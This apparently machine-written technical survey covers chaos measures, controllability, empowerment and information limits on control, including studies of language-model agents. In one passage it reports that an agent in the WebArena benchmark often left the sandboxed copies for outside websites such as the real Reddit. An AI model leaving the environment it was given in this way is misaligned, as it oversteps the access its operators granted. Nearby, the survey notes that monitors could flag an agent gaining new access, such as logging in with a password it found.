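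A later method, GIFT, reduces the exponent much further. It records 128 runs of a trained policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It then continues training the policy with a new reward that replaces the original. At each step, it finds the recorded observation closest to the current one and rewards the policy for ending up near the observation that came next in the recording. This gives the policy a particular trajectory to return to, which the original reward did not.

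Young and Pugeault tested GIFT on walkers and humanoids, with three seeds and 100 starting states. They again measured distances between simulator states, but calculated error growth from derivatives instead of displaced copies. For SAC on Humanoid Walk, the largest exponent fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, so errors doubled about every 200 steps instead of every 3.6. The remaining exponent would amount to 30-fold growth over 1,000 steps and is hard to distinguish from zero. The average reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940, so most of the chaos in the original policy was unnecessary for walking.

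The paper reports that exponents fell about tenfold for both SAC and PPO, the other algorithm it tested. That is accurate for SAC, but PPO's exponents usually fell by much less, and on Walker Walk the exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526. PPO's results also show that comparing agents by their exponents can mislead. PPO never learned to control the humanoid and earned only 28 out of 1,000 on Humanoid Walk before GIFT, yet its exponent of 0.0117 makes it look far more stable than the SAC policy that could walk.

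Other researchers have measured exponents while agents are still learning. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, calculates its exponent from distances between the agents' parameters, so the exponent describes training rather than a finished policy.

### What counts as the state of a language model?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each to the text it reads before writing the next. Its state is the whole text so far, which gets longer at every step and can change only by whole tokens. The definition of an exponent requires states that can be arbitrarily close together, but two different texts always differ by at least one token. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, lists the exponent of ordinary text generation as not yet measured. Researchers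 have measured several related quantities, each with its own definition of state and distance.

One approach makes the state continuous. A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed models the average of all token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability, instead of the embedding of one chosen token. The prompt stayed fixed and only the latest average was fed back, so the state was a single list of 896 numbers in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Jones ran two copies with states 10⁻⁶ apart, rescaled the gap after every step, and averaged its growth over 300 steps.

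The loop could settle into repeating text or become chaotic, depending on the sampling temperature (how evenly the model spreads its probabilities) and on a vector that Jones added to the model's internal activity. Across prompts, the highest exponents in the smallest model ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 nats per step. Chaos also occurred in much larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters. But in one sample of 192 settings that looked chaotic over 300 steps, 49 eventually settled into a repeating cycle, some only after tens of thousands of steps.

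Jones's analysis also includes a Lyapunov function, or energy, for models that use the same embeddings for input and output. If the transformer, the network between the model's input and output, passed its input straight through, this energy would fall at every step by at least half the squared length of the step. The loop could not then have cycles or chaotic motion, because a system that returned to an earlier state would have to regain the energy it had lost. Any cycles or chaotic motion in these models therefore depend on the transformer.

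In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to the prompt embeddings of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and tracked its hidden states (internal activity). The model generated text as usual, except that it always chose the most likely token. Their main measure was cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors (lists of numbers), taken over windows of 16 tokens. They also compared embeddings of whole sentences.

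In about 90% of pairs, the two copies at first wrote identical text, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. When one copy then chose a different token, the distance jumped. An exponential curve fits this pattern badly, so Jaca and colleagues don't offer a reliable overall exponent. They suggest instead counting the tokens until the two texts first differ, which is easier to interpret.

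Making the initial displacement smaller doesn't solve the problem, because computers round numbers. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, moved the input embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B by tiny amounts and measured the change in its final hidden state. Most steps had no effect, but a few caused jumps, so the median ratio of output change to input change was zero while the mean was in the millions. The exponent is defined in the limit of zero displacement. That limit can't be reached for a model running on a real computer, so any estimate has to be reported with the size of the displacement.

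Exponents can also describe a single pass through a model's layers, with each layer counted as a time step. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) defines such "quasi-Lyapunov exponents". Farid calculated how much each layer of two small models stretches a change in the internal activity for a 16-token text. In the smaller model, Pythia-70M, training raised the average for individual layers from 0.75 to 2.32 nats, after adjusting for growth in the activity itself. The exponent for the whole stack of layers rose only from 0.87 to about 1.1 nats per layer, because the directions that successive layers stretch most became less aligned. These figures measure how sensitive one prediction is to its input, not whether an agent corrects its mistakes.

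Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five language-model agents debate policy questions for 20 rounds. They defined a committee's state as its average preference among three options and measured the straight-line distance between two such states. They then calculated the slope, from round 3 to round 20, of the logarithm of the average distance.

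On one question, repeated runs separated at a rate of 0.0221 per round when all five agents used the same model and had no assigned roles. Assigning roles raised the rate to 0.0541, and using different models without roles raised it to 0.0947. Since the runs used identical prompts at a temperature of zero, the initial differences came from the companies' servers. In a separate test on a fully deterministic system, small wording changes that preserved the meaning also led to growing differences and often a different decision.

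Shimao and colleagues present their rate as a practical index of instability, not as proof of chaos. They are right to be cautious, because even the highest rate means only fivefold growth over 17 rounds, which is too little to distinguish exponential growth from steady growth. The average preference also captures only part of a committee's state. Two committees can have the same average preference for different reasons and later diverge.

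There is little evidence so far that these exponents predict how well a language model performs. Jones compared them with the accuracy of ordinary answers to 4,000 multiplication problems. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts for which its feedback loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems.

An exponent may also depend on the instructions as much as on the model. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly gave a model its own output and compared sentence embeddings, using a similarity score adjusted to match human judgments. The texts settled around one meaning when the model was told to paraphrase, but kept drifting when it was told to negate. Tacheny didn't calculate exponents, but they would probably differ between the two instructions.

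## What an agent could reach: controllability and empowerment

A basin of attraction or a Lyapunov exponent describes how a system behaves under its current policy. Control theorists also study what a system could do across all possible policies. That depends on the agent's body and surroundings, for example how hard it can push and how the world responds.

### Controllability and what it costs

Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, call a system controllable over a period of time if, for any two states, some sequence of actions takes it from one to the other in that time. For linear systems there is an exact test. Suppose

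next x = Ax + Bu

where x is a list of n state variables, u is the action, and A and B are fixed matrices. By a theorem of the engineer Rudolf Kalman, the system is controllable, given at least n steps, if and only if the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. B is the direction in which a push moves the state at once, AB is the direction in which the same push has moved it one step later, and so on.

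A puck on frictionless ice has two state variables, position and velocity. At each step the velocity adds to the position, and a push adds to the velocity. A push at first changes only the velocity, so B is (0, 1), but a step later it has also changed the position, so AB is (1, 1). The puck is controllable because these directions are independent. Two identical rooms whose heaters share one dial are not controllable, because every setting warms both rooms equally, so B and AB both point along (1, 1). If the rooms start at the same temperature, no dial setting can make one warmer than the other.

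*Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018) notes that a system that changes in steps can also be uncontrollable when given too little time. For example, a single push cannot both move a puck and stop it.

Kalman's test gives only a yes or a no. The controllability Gramian gives the cost. Over k steps it is

W = Σ (AᵐB)(AᵐB)ᵀ, for m from 0 to k − 1

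where the raised T means that rows and columns change places. The least energy (the sum of the squared pushes) that takes the system from zero to a state x is

least energy = xᵀ W⁻¹ x

For the puck and two steps, W has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). *The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems* (2025) explains that each diagonal entry of the inverse is the energy needed to move one variable by one unit while the others end at zero. Moving the puck one unit and leaving it at rest therefore takes an energy of 2, from a push of 1 to start it and a push of −1 to stop it. With three steps the energy falls to 0.5, because the puck can glide for a step between the two pushes, so each push can be half the size.

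The doubling position from the earlier example is controllable too. Without a push, it would go from x to 4x in two steps, so the pushes have to cancel 4x. Since W = 1 + 4 = 5, the least energy needed is 16x²/5, or 3.2x². The minimum is 4x² for one step and approaches 3x² as the time allowed grows. From a start at 0.2, these formulas give 0.16 for one step and 0.12 for unlimited time, which are the amounts of energy that controllers A and B use. So no controller that reaches zero in one step uses less energy than A, and no controller that brings the position to zero uses less than B.

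### When pushes have a limit

Kalman's test and the Gramian both assume that a push can be any size. Under that assumption, an agent can bring the doubling position back to zero from 5 or from 5,000. If pushes are limited to 1, it can do so in one step only from within 1/2 of zero, in two steps from within 3/4, and in three from within 7/8. As the number of steps grows, this distance approaches 1 but never reaches it. The states from which some sequence of allowed pushes leads to the target are called the controllable set.

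The reachable set contains the states that the agent can get to from a given start. It can be very different from the set of states from which the agent can return to that start. In one example, an agent starting from zero can reach any position within 1 of zero in one step, within 3 in two steps and within 7 in three, but it can easily reach positions from which it can never return.

All four controllers have the same controllable set, the positions between −1 and 1, because the push limit and the doubling are the same for all four. The basin for zero fills all of this set under A and B, a quarter of it under C and none of it under D. Dividing the basin's size by that of the controllable set gives a score for the policy alone. It also settles which range of starts to use when measuring basin stability. A scored only 50% when the starts ranged from −2 to 2, but no policy could have done better.

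### Ranking systems by their Gramians

The Gramian is a matrix, so ranking systems by it requires reducing it to one number. Summers and colleagues describe several ways to do this, and the table applies four of them to two hypothetical systems, each with two state variables. The first system is very easy to move in one direction and very hard to move in the other, with Gramian eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01. In the second, both eigenvalues are 2.

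| Summary of the Gramian | What a researcher reads from it | Lopsided system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Ease of movement, added over directions | 100.01 | 4 |
| Trace of the inverse, divided by 2 | Average energy for a move of one unit | 50 | 0.5 |
| Determinant | Volume reachable with one unit of energy (squared and rescaled) | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | Ease of movement in the hardest direction | 0.01 | 2 |

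The lopsided system scores better on the trace but worse on every other measure. *Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control* (2016) observes that maximizing the trace usually makes the easy directions even easier to control and neglects the hardest few. The paper considers this acceptable for large networks, where controlling every direction is rarely necessary, but a serious drawback for small ones.

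Researchers often use the trace because they can't compute the inverse accurately. *Developmental increases in white matter network controllability support a growing diversity*, a study of the brain, gives this reason but overstates the relationship between the two traces by calling them inversely proportional. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (2013) shows only that the average energy is at least n divided by the trace. For the lopsided system, this lower bound is 0.02, while the true average is 50.

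A positive smallest eigenvalue can also mislead. An influential study of brain networks reported that a single region could in theory control the whole brain. Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2017), in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability*, pointed out that the study's own smallest eigenvalue was about 2.5 × 10⁻²³, with an uncertainty twice as large. Even if it is above zero, the energy needed is of the order of 10²³, so the brain is not controllable from one region in practice. Tu and colleagues then rewired the brain networks at random and found the same relationship between a region's connections and its controllability scores. A ranking of regions may therefore show little more than which ones have the most connections. (The argument went on: *Brain Controllability* (2019) cites a published reply to the warnings and disputes the matter further.)

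The best way to divide influence among variables can also depend on their units. *Relationship Between Controllability Scoring and Optimal Experimental Design* (Sato, 2026) gives an example with two variables that don't affect each other. Dividing a fixed budget of influence equally between them minimizes the average energy needed to move them. Switching the first variable from meters to centimeters doesn't change the system, but it reduces that variable's share to about 1%, because moving it by one unit now takes much less energy. Sato proves that a division based on the determinant doesn't depend on the units, which is a good reason to prefer it when the variables are as different as angles and speeds.

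### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent could influence what it later observes. They treated the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the messages that go in, and its later sensor readings are what comes out. A channel's capacity is the most information that can pass through it. If the agent can observe the state directly, then

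empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the current state, A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all possible probabilities p(a) of choosing each action.

The action probabilities used to calculate empowerment don't describe how the agent behaves. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that the agent calculates only how it *could* affect the world. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) therefore use separate policies for calculating empowerment and for acting.

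The maximum matters because many actions may do the same thing. In an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one outcome and the last leads to another. If the agent chose each action with equal probability, the mutual information between action and outcome would be only 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose the last action half the time.

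Varied outcomes aren't enough for empowerment either. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent in front of a television showing random noise. The agent's future observations are extremely varied, but they contribute nothing to its empowerment unless it can control the pixels.

In the doubling example, suppose an observer can tell positions apart to within 1/8. From zero, one push can put the position anywhere between −1 and 1, which is 16 distinguishable places, so empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. It is the same under all four controllers, and also at a position of 100, where the agent can no longer get back to zero but can still choose among 16 places around 200. If the observer can tell positions apart to within 1/16, empowerment rises to 5 bits, so two agents' scores are comparable only at the same resolution.

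Instability can increase empowerment. When the position doubles by itself at each step, the agent can reach 48 places in two steps, or 5.6 bits. If the position halved instead, the agent could reach only 24 places, or 4.6 bits. Tiomkin and colleagues, who relate empowerment to Lyapunov exponents, used this effect to balance a pendulum. Their agent had no reward and always moved toward states of higher empowerment. Its motor was far too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent swung it back and forth, brought it upright after about 13 seconds and kept it there. A tiny push can make an upright pendulum fall either way, so the agent can reach more future states from there than when the pendulum hangs down.

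The original definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, so it is open loop. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which each action can depend on everything that has happened so far. This can matter when noise disturbs the system along the way.

Empowerment can be calculated exactly in small worlds, but Tiomkin and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their alternative assumes that pushes and random noise are small, so that the effects of a push are nearly linear. Each independent direction of influence then contributes ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power) bits, and the agent divides its total power among the directions to maximize the sum. Zhao and colleagues had earlier used a similar approximation for systems with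 unknown equations, training a neural network to predict the effects of actions.

### Effective empowerment, and two agents that test it

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure the influence of the actions an agent in fact takes. They define effective empowerment as

average, over the states s that the agent visits, of I(a; s\* | s)

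where a is the agent's action in state s, and s\* is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. Unlike empowerment, this depends on the policy. Song and colleagues propose it as a proxy for general capability that needs no goals or rewards. Their reasoning is that an agent with more influence over its future should do better on average across many different goals.

The four controllers pose a problem for the claim. Each computes its push from the position, so the push adds no information once the position is known. All four therefore have an effective empowerment of zero, and A, which never fails from any start inside the controllable set, scores the same as D.

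An agent that pushes at random does much better. For comparison, another agent picks one of the 16 places between −1 and 1 at random, goes there in one step and stays. The table shows how many bits of information each agent's first push shares with its later position when the agent starts at zero.

| Agent | One step later | Two steps later | Much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes at random | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
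| Picks a random target and stays there | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A, B, C or D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking further ahead distinguishes the agent with a target from the random agent, whose later pushes blur the effect of its first. But effective empowerment is an average over all the states an agent visits. Once the agent with a target has reached it, its position reveals what the target is, so its later pushes carry no information. Over ten steps it averages 0.4 bits, while the random agent gets at least 1 bit at every step. The random agent therefore scores higher, even though it soon loses all control of its position.

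Song and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem, adapted from earlier work, that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on average reward. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread evenly over the states and that the agent prefers better actions to worse ones, though not perfectly. The random agent breaks the second assumption. The "reward" in the theorem also includes a bonus for unpredictable actions, so the limit does not apply to reward alone. In addition, a lower limit of zero provides no information about A.

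The study's agents were less extreme than these. The researchers gave them different goals in different runs and did not use the goals in the calculation. A capable agent would then take different actions in the same state, depending on its goal, and each action would carry some information about where it was heading.

### Estimating it from text

Counting how often each action leads to each state works in a small world but not with text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a program that compares strings would treat them as different states. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, addresses this problem.

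1. Run the agent many times, and record observations, actions and later observations.
2. Turn each text into a short list of numbers with a pretrained language model, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Train a network to pick the true later observation out of a batch of others, given the current observation.
4. Train it to do the same given the current observation and the action.
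5. Subtract the score for step 3 from the score for step 4, and average.

If knowing the action makes the true future much easier to pick out, the action had a lot of influence. The gain from knowing the action equals effective empowerment only with perfect training and unlimited batches. In practice, some bias remains, either upward or downward. In one comparison, the method averaged 0.149 bits in Gridworld, where direct calculation gave 0.134, and 0.223 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where direct calculation gave 0.295. Some estimates are negative, which is impossible for mutual information.

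These two games were small enough for Song and colleagues to check the method's estimates by direct calculation. In Gridworld, a language model moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing boxes. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks among three rods. The estimates for individual states had Spearman correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. (A Spearman correlation compares rank orders, and is 1 if they match exactly.) As expected, the estimates were lowest when fixed boxes walled the agent in, higher when it had a way out, and highest when it could move the boxes.

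The evidence that EELMA copes with varied wording is mixed. After another language model paraphrased the observations, EELMA's errors for individual states were much smaller than direct counting's in both games. But in a similar test in the appendix, its average estimate for the Tower of Hanoi fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025. Song and colleagues acknowledge there that the method is more robust in Gridworld.

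### Does it track performance?

In the games, effective empowerment rose and fell with average reward across 1,600 runs of Gridworld and 800 of the Tower of Hanoi. The runs varied the model, the prompt and the agent's memory. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving the agent its three previous responses raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

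The results in more realistic settings are weaker. WebArena is a set of tasks on copies of real websites, and τ-bench simulates customer-service work in which the agent calls software tools. On WebArena, the Spearman correlation between effective empowerment and reward is 0.39 across 16 model-site pairs (four models on four sites). On τ-bench, it is 0.71 across six model-task pairs (three sizes of one model on two types of task). With so few pairs, unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven in either case. Simpler measures, such as the variety of an agent's actions, mostly did worse.

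Within three of the four WebArena sites, the correlations were much higher, from 0.83 to 0.94, though each correlation is based on only four models. The choice of reward also matters. Song and colleagues used discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. GPT-4o scored best on this measure and also had the highest effective empowerment, but o3 completed slightly more tasks (99 of 655, compared with GPT-4o's 92).

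The exceptions resemble the random agent. On the τ-bench retail tasks, where all the models failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models had higher scores. They invented many kinds of invalid tool call and got many kinds of error message back, so their actions predicted what they would see next. On the WebArena copy of Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B visited outside websites, often the real Reddit, in about 40% of its runs, which raised its score but did not help with its tasks. On the shopping site, score and task success were unrelated, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page.

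Effective empowerment may be more useful for spotting important moments than for ranking agents. In a version of WebArena that required a login, GPT-4o found the password and logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. Nobody had specified in advance that logging in mattered. Someone monitoring an agent could use such jumps to notice when it gains access to something new, although the separate result for usernames was not statistically significant.

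### Language models as the thing under control

Other researchers have applied controllability to language models, but they treat the model as the system being controlled, like the puck, and the person writing the prompt as the controller. These studies therefore measure how far people can steer a model, not how strongly the model steers anything else. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, which also treats edits to a model's weights or internal activity as control inputs.

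*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines the reachable set of a text as all the outputs a language model can be made to produce by adding a prompt of at most k tokens to that text. A model is "k-ε controllable" on a collection of texts, each paired with a desired output, if the desired output is reachable in all but a fraction ε of cases. The researchers searched for prompts by computer and found that a few tokens could often make even the least likely next token the most likely one. The search gives only a lower bound on the reachable set, because it may miss prompts that work.

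*Taming AI Bots* (2023) uses a stricter definition because a well-trained model has some chance of producing any meaningful sentence. Under this definition, a model is controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model almost certain to produce that sentence, or one with the same meaning, within a limited time.

Neither definition says how easily an ordinary user could steer a model. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, address this by sampling prompts of a fixed kind. They divide some property of the output, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1, into N bins, and then test m prompts, where

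m ≥ max( N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample then includes every bin that a random prompt hits with probability p or more. For ten bins, with p and δ both at 5%, 104 prompts are enough. The formula applies even if we don't know how the model works. To find which bins are controllable, not just reachable from one start, Cheng and colleagues repeat the test from many opening messages and keep the bins reached every time.

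One experiment tested whether three small models could write stories at a requested level of formality when told after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. None could reach every level within five turns. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The feedback often made the models overshoot. Larger models were easier to control, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a model that ignored the request and chose a level at random.

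Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile, but they show only that the models were not controllable with the prompts tested. They had checked by hand that some input could produce the requested levels of formality. Their study samples inputs that a typical user might try, which resembles measuring effective empowerment, while *What's the Magic Word?* searches for the best input, which resembles measuring empowerment. A model that a search program can steer easily may still be hard for a person to steer.

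## How much an agent must know in order to steer

Empowerment measures the information that passes from an agent's actions to the world. An agent also gets information from the world by observing it before acting, and several theorems bound what the agent can achieve without that information.

An early one is the law of requisite variety. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described a game played on a table of letters. One player stands for a disturbance and picks a row. The other stands for a regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where they cross is the outcome. If no column contains the same letter twice, r rows and c columns leave at least r/c different outcomes, however well the regulator plays. Eight disturbances and four responses, for example, leave at least two. Measured in bits, the law is

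variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

which here is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Ashby's slogan was that "only variety can destroy variety", but this depends on the condition about columns. A tortoise's shell makes many different blows equally harmless, and it has only one response. Ashby allowed for such cases by subtracting a further term for whatever the world blocks by itself. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that people often quote the law without this term. Its counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment by doing only two things, speeding up its random movements or slowing them down.

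### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

A regulator with many responses is no use if it picks them without looking. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, therefore counted the information behind the responses instead of the responses themselves. Their theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X;C)

X is the state before the agent acts and X′ is the state afterwards, so the left side is the entropy that the policy removes. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action C, or how much an observer could learn about the starting state by seeing the action. B is the most entropy that any blind (open-loop) policy, which chooses its action without regard to the state, could remove from any distribution of starting states.

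The theorem needs B because some systems lose entropy without being observed. A ball in a valley ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, so doing nothing removes all the uncertainty about its position. B can also be negative. In the doubling example, a blind push only shifts the position, while the doubling adds one bit of uncertainty at every step. The agent therefore needs at least one bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing, which is a simple case of the data-rate theorem.

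In a later proof, Touchette and Lloyd imagine that an observer sees the agent take a particular action c. The observer can work out which starting states were likely, given that action. From this narrower set of states, the agent does exactly what a blind policy that always chose c would do, so it removes at most B bits:

H(X′|c) ≥ H(X|c) − B

Averaging over the agent's actions gives H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − B, where both entropies are those that remain once the action is known. Somebody who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) is at least H(X′|C). Therefore

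H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + H(X) − H(X|C)

and H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information I(X;C).

An agent can sometimes reach this limit exactly. Suppose a system is in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent can either leave it alone or flip it. Neither action removes any entropy if the agent chooses blindly, so B is 0. An agent that sees the state can flip every 1 to a 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the system ends up at 0 only 90% of the time. The agent then removes 0.53 bits of entropy, which equals the information it gets from the sensor.

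### A guessing game

In most problems, information helps less than this. Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

The best a blind player can do is enter the same string every time, such as 11111. The computer then outputs 00000 for two of its 32 strings, so the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who can see the first few digits copies them and fills in the rest with 1s.

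| Digits seen | Final entropy, bits | Entropy removed | Information the theorem implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | None |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | None |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | None |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | None |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | At least 1.17 bits |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | At least 4 bits |

The last column is the entropy removed minus B, and B is 1 bit in this game. To see why, suppose the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111. A blind player who enters 11111 then always gets 00000, which removes the whole bit of entropy.

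Touchette and Lloyd say that each bit of information allows at most one further bit of entropy reduction. This is true of the total reduction, measured from B, but not of each additional digit, since the fifth digit alone removes 2.83 bits.

The theorem also understates what the players know. A player who removes 2.17 bits has seen four digits, but an observer can infer only 1.17 bits of that knowledge. Changing the starting strings can narrow this gap. If they all end in 1, the player who sees four digits always guesses correctly and removes 4 bits, so the observer can infer at least 3.

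A harsher version of the game shows why B has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. B is now 0, because a blind player can't remove entropy, and adds none when the starting string is certain. Now let the computer choose between just two strings. A player who sees the choice removes 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information. The best blind player guesses right half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48 bits. If B were calculated from this starting distribution alone, it would be −2.48 bits, and the theorem would wrongly imply that the player who sees the choice can't remove 1 bit.

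### How much one bit of observation can unlock

John Wentworth asked how many additional bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible. His initial guess was one.

Wentworth imagined giving an agent a random goal and letting it observe something before it acts. He used "bits of optimization" to mean how much the outcome could reveal about the goal, not how improbable the outcome is. This roughly measures how many different results the agent can produce on request. An agent that can reliably produce any of eight results has 3 bits. The measure is close to empowerment, except that the agent's action can depend on what it observes.

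The guess is right in a simple case. Suppose the agent picks a binary digit, and the outcome is 1 if it differs from a hidden random digit and 0 if they match. An agent that can't see the hidden digit gets a random outcome whatever it picks, so it has 0 bits. An agent that can see the hidden digit can choose the outcome, so it has 1 bit.

An agent can gain far more bits of optimization than it observes. Suppose it can write a million-bit message, but only if it also enters a random 50-bit password. If it has to guess the password, it succeeds about once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so on average it controls roughly a billionth of a bit. Once it has observed the password, it controls all million bits. Fifty bits of observation therefore add about a million bits of optimization, and a longer message would make the gain larger.

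Wentworth suggested that the gain might still be limited relative to what the agent could do blind. An agent that can't see a binary digit can guess it and be right half the time, so seeing it might at most double the count. But in the hidden-digit example the count rose from 0 to 1, and doubling 0 still gives 0.

The lock doesn't contradict the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, because the theorem is about the entropy that one policy removes, not the number of results an agent could choose between. Suppose the lock protects a memory that holds a million random bits. An agent that knows the password can remove a million bits of entropy by erasing the memory, although it has seen only 50 bits. B covers every starting distribution, including those where the password is fixed. For those, a blind policy that happens to enter the right password also removes a million bits, so B is a million bits and the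 agent is within the limit.

A third way to count is in doublings of a gambler's money. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026) builds on John Kelly's result about gamblers who reinvest everything they win. With the best betting strategy, a tip raises the long-run growth rate of their money by exactly the mutual information between the tip and the outcome. On a fair coin at even odds, a tip that is right 90% of the time adds 0.53 doublings per bet, the same number as for the faulty sensor. Counting in doublings also makes the password look less extraordinary, because its 50 bits multiply the average number of bits that the agent controls by 2⁵⁰, which is 50 doublings.

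Qian proposes this as a general law for agents that turn resources into progress, and reports that it held approximately in tests on small language models. The law assumes that resources compound as a gambler's money does, which many goals don't require.

### When low entropy is not the goal

Entropy does not depend on the goal, so controllers B and D each remove 1 bit per step when the position starts within 1/2 of zero, although D steers toward the wrong place. Some goals require high entropy. A good poker player varies between raising, calling and folding with the same hand, because opponents can exploit a predictable player.

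The blind baseline can also make the theorem uninformative. Suppose it rains half the time, and an agent wants to be outdoors, with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it isn't. An agent that always succeeds turns 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather into a certain outcome. But an agent that always stays at home always fails, which is also a certain outcome. B is therefore 1 bit, so the theorem does not imply that the successful agent has even noticed the weather.

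Replacing entropy with expected utility makes the theorem useless. The average improvement in utility can't exceed the improvement from the best combination of starting state and action. A blind policy achieves that improvement if it always takes that action and the system always starts in that state. No agent can beat this baseline, however much it observes, so an agent's success would never imply that it had any information.

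In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail proved a version that avoids both problems. The goal is now a distribution G over outcomes. If P is the distribution of outcomes that a policy produces in a particular situation, its loss there is the KL divergence D(G‖P), and its overall loss L is the average over situations. When the goal is simply to succeed, the loss in each situation is −log₂ of the chance of success. The theorem is

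I(X;C) ≥ L_blind − L − correction

where X is the situation and L_blind is the lowest loss that any blind policy could achieve. This blind policy faces the same mix of situations as the agent, so it can't benefit from a convenient starting distribution.

The correction arises because the agent's outcomes may not match the goal exactly. Let P̄ be the distribution of outcomes if the agent chose each action as often as before but without looking. The correction is then the average over situations of

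Σ (G − P) log₂ (P / P̄)

summed over outcomes. It is zero if the agent meets the goal exactly, and as L approaches zero it shrinks at least as fast as the square root of L.

In the umbrella example, the best blind policy is to go out every day and toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. This succeeds half the time, so L_blind is 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds has no loss and no correction, so it must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. If the agent always goes out but chooses correctly only 99% of the time in either weather, its loss is 0.01 bits and the correction is 0.07. The theorem then implies that it has at least 0.92 bits, which is exactly the amount of information its choices carry about the weather.

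Another of Dovetail's examples is an agent that maintains a computer service with six possible faults and five possible repairs. At least one repair works for each fault. For simplicity, suppose the faults are equally likely, one repair fixes two of them, and each of the other four repairs fixes one of the remaining faults. The best blind policy chooses the more useful repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its loss is 2.25 bits, so an agent that always picks the right repair must have at least 2.25 bits of information about the fault.

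The entropy version implies that the agent needs only 0.26 bits of information. The agent removes 2.58 bits, the entropy of six equally likely faults, but B, the most a blind policy can remove, is 2.32 bits. A blind policy removes that much when the starting distribution contains only five of the faults, all equally likely, and the policy always tries the repair for the sixth. The repair always fails, so the outcome is certain and its entropy is zero.

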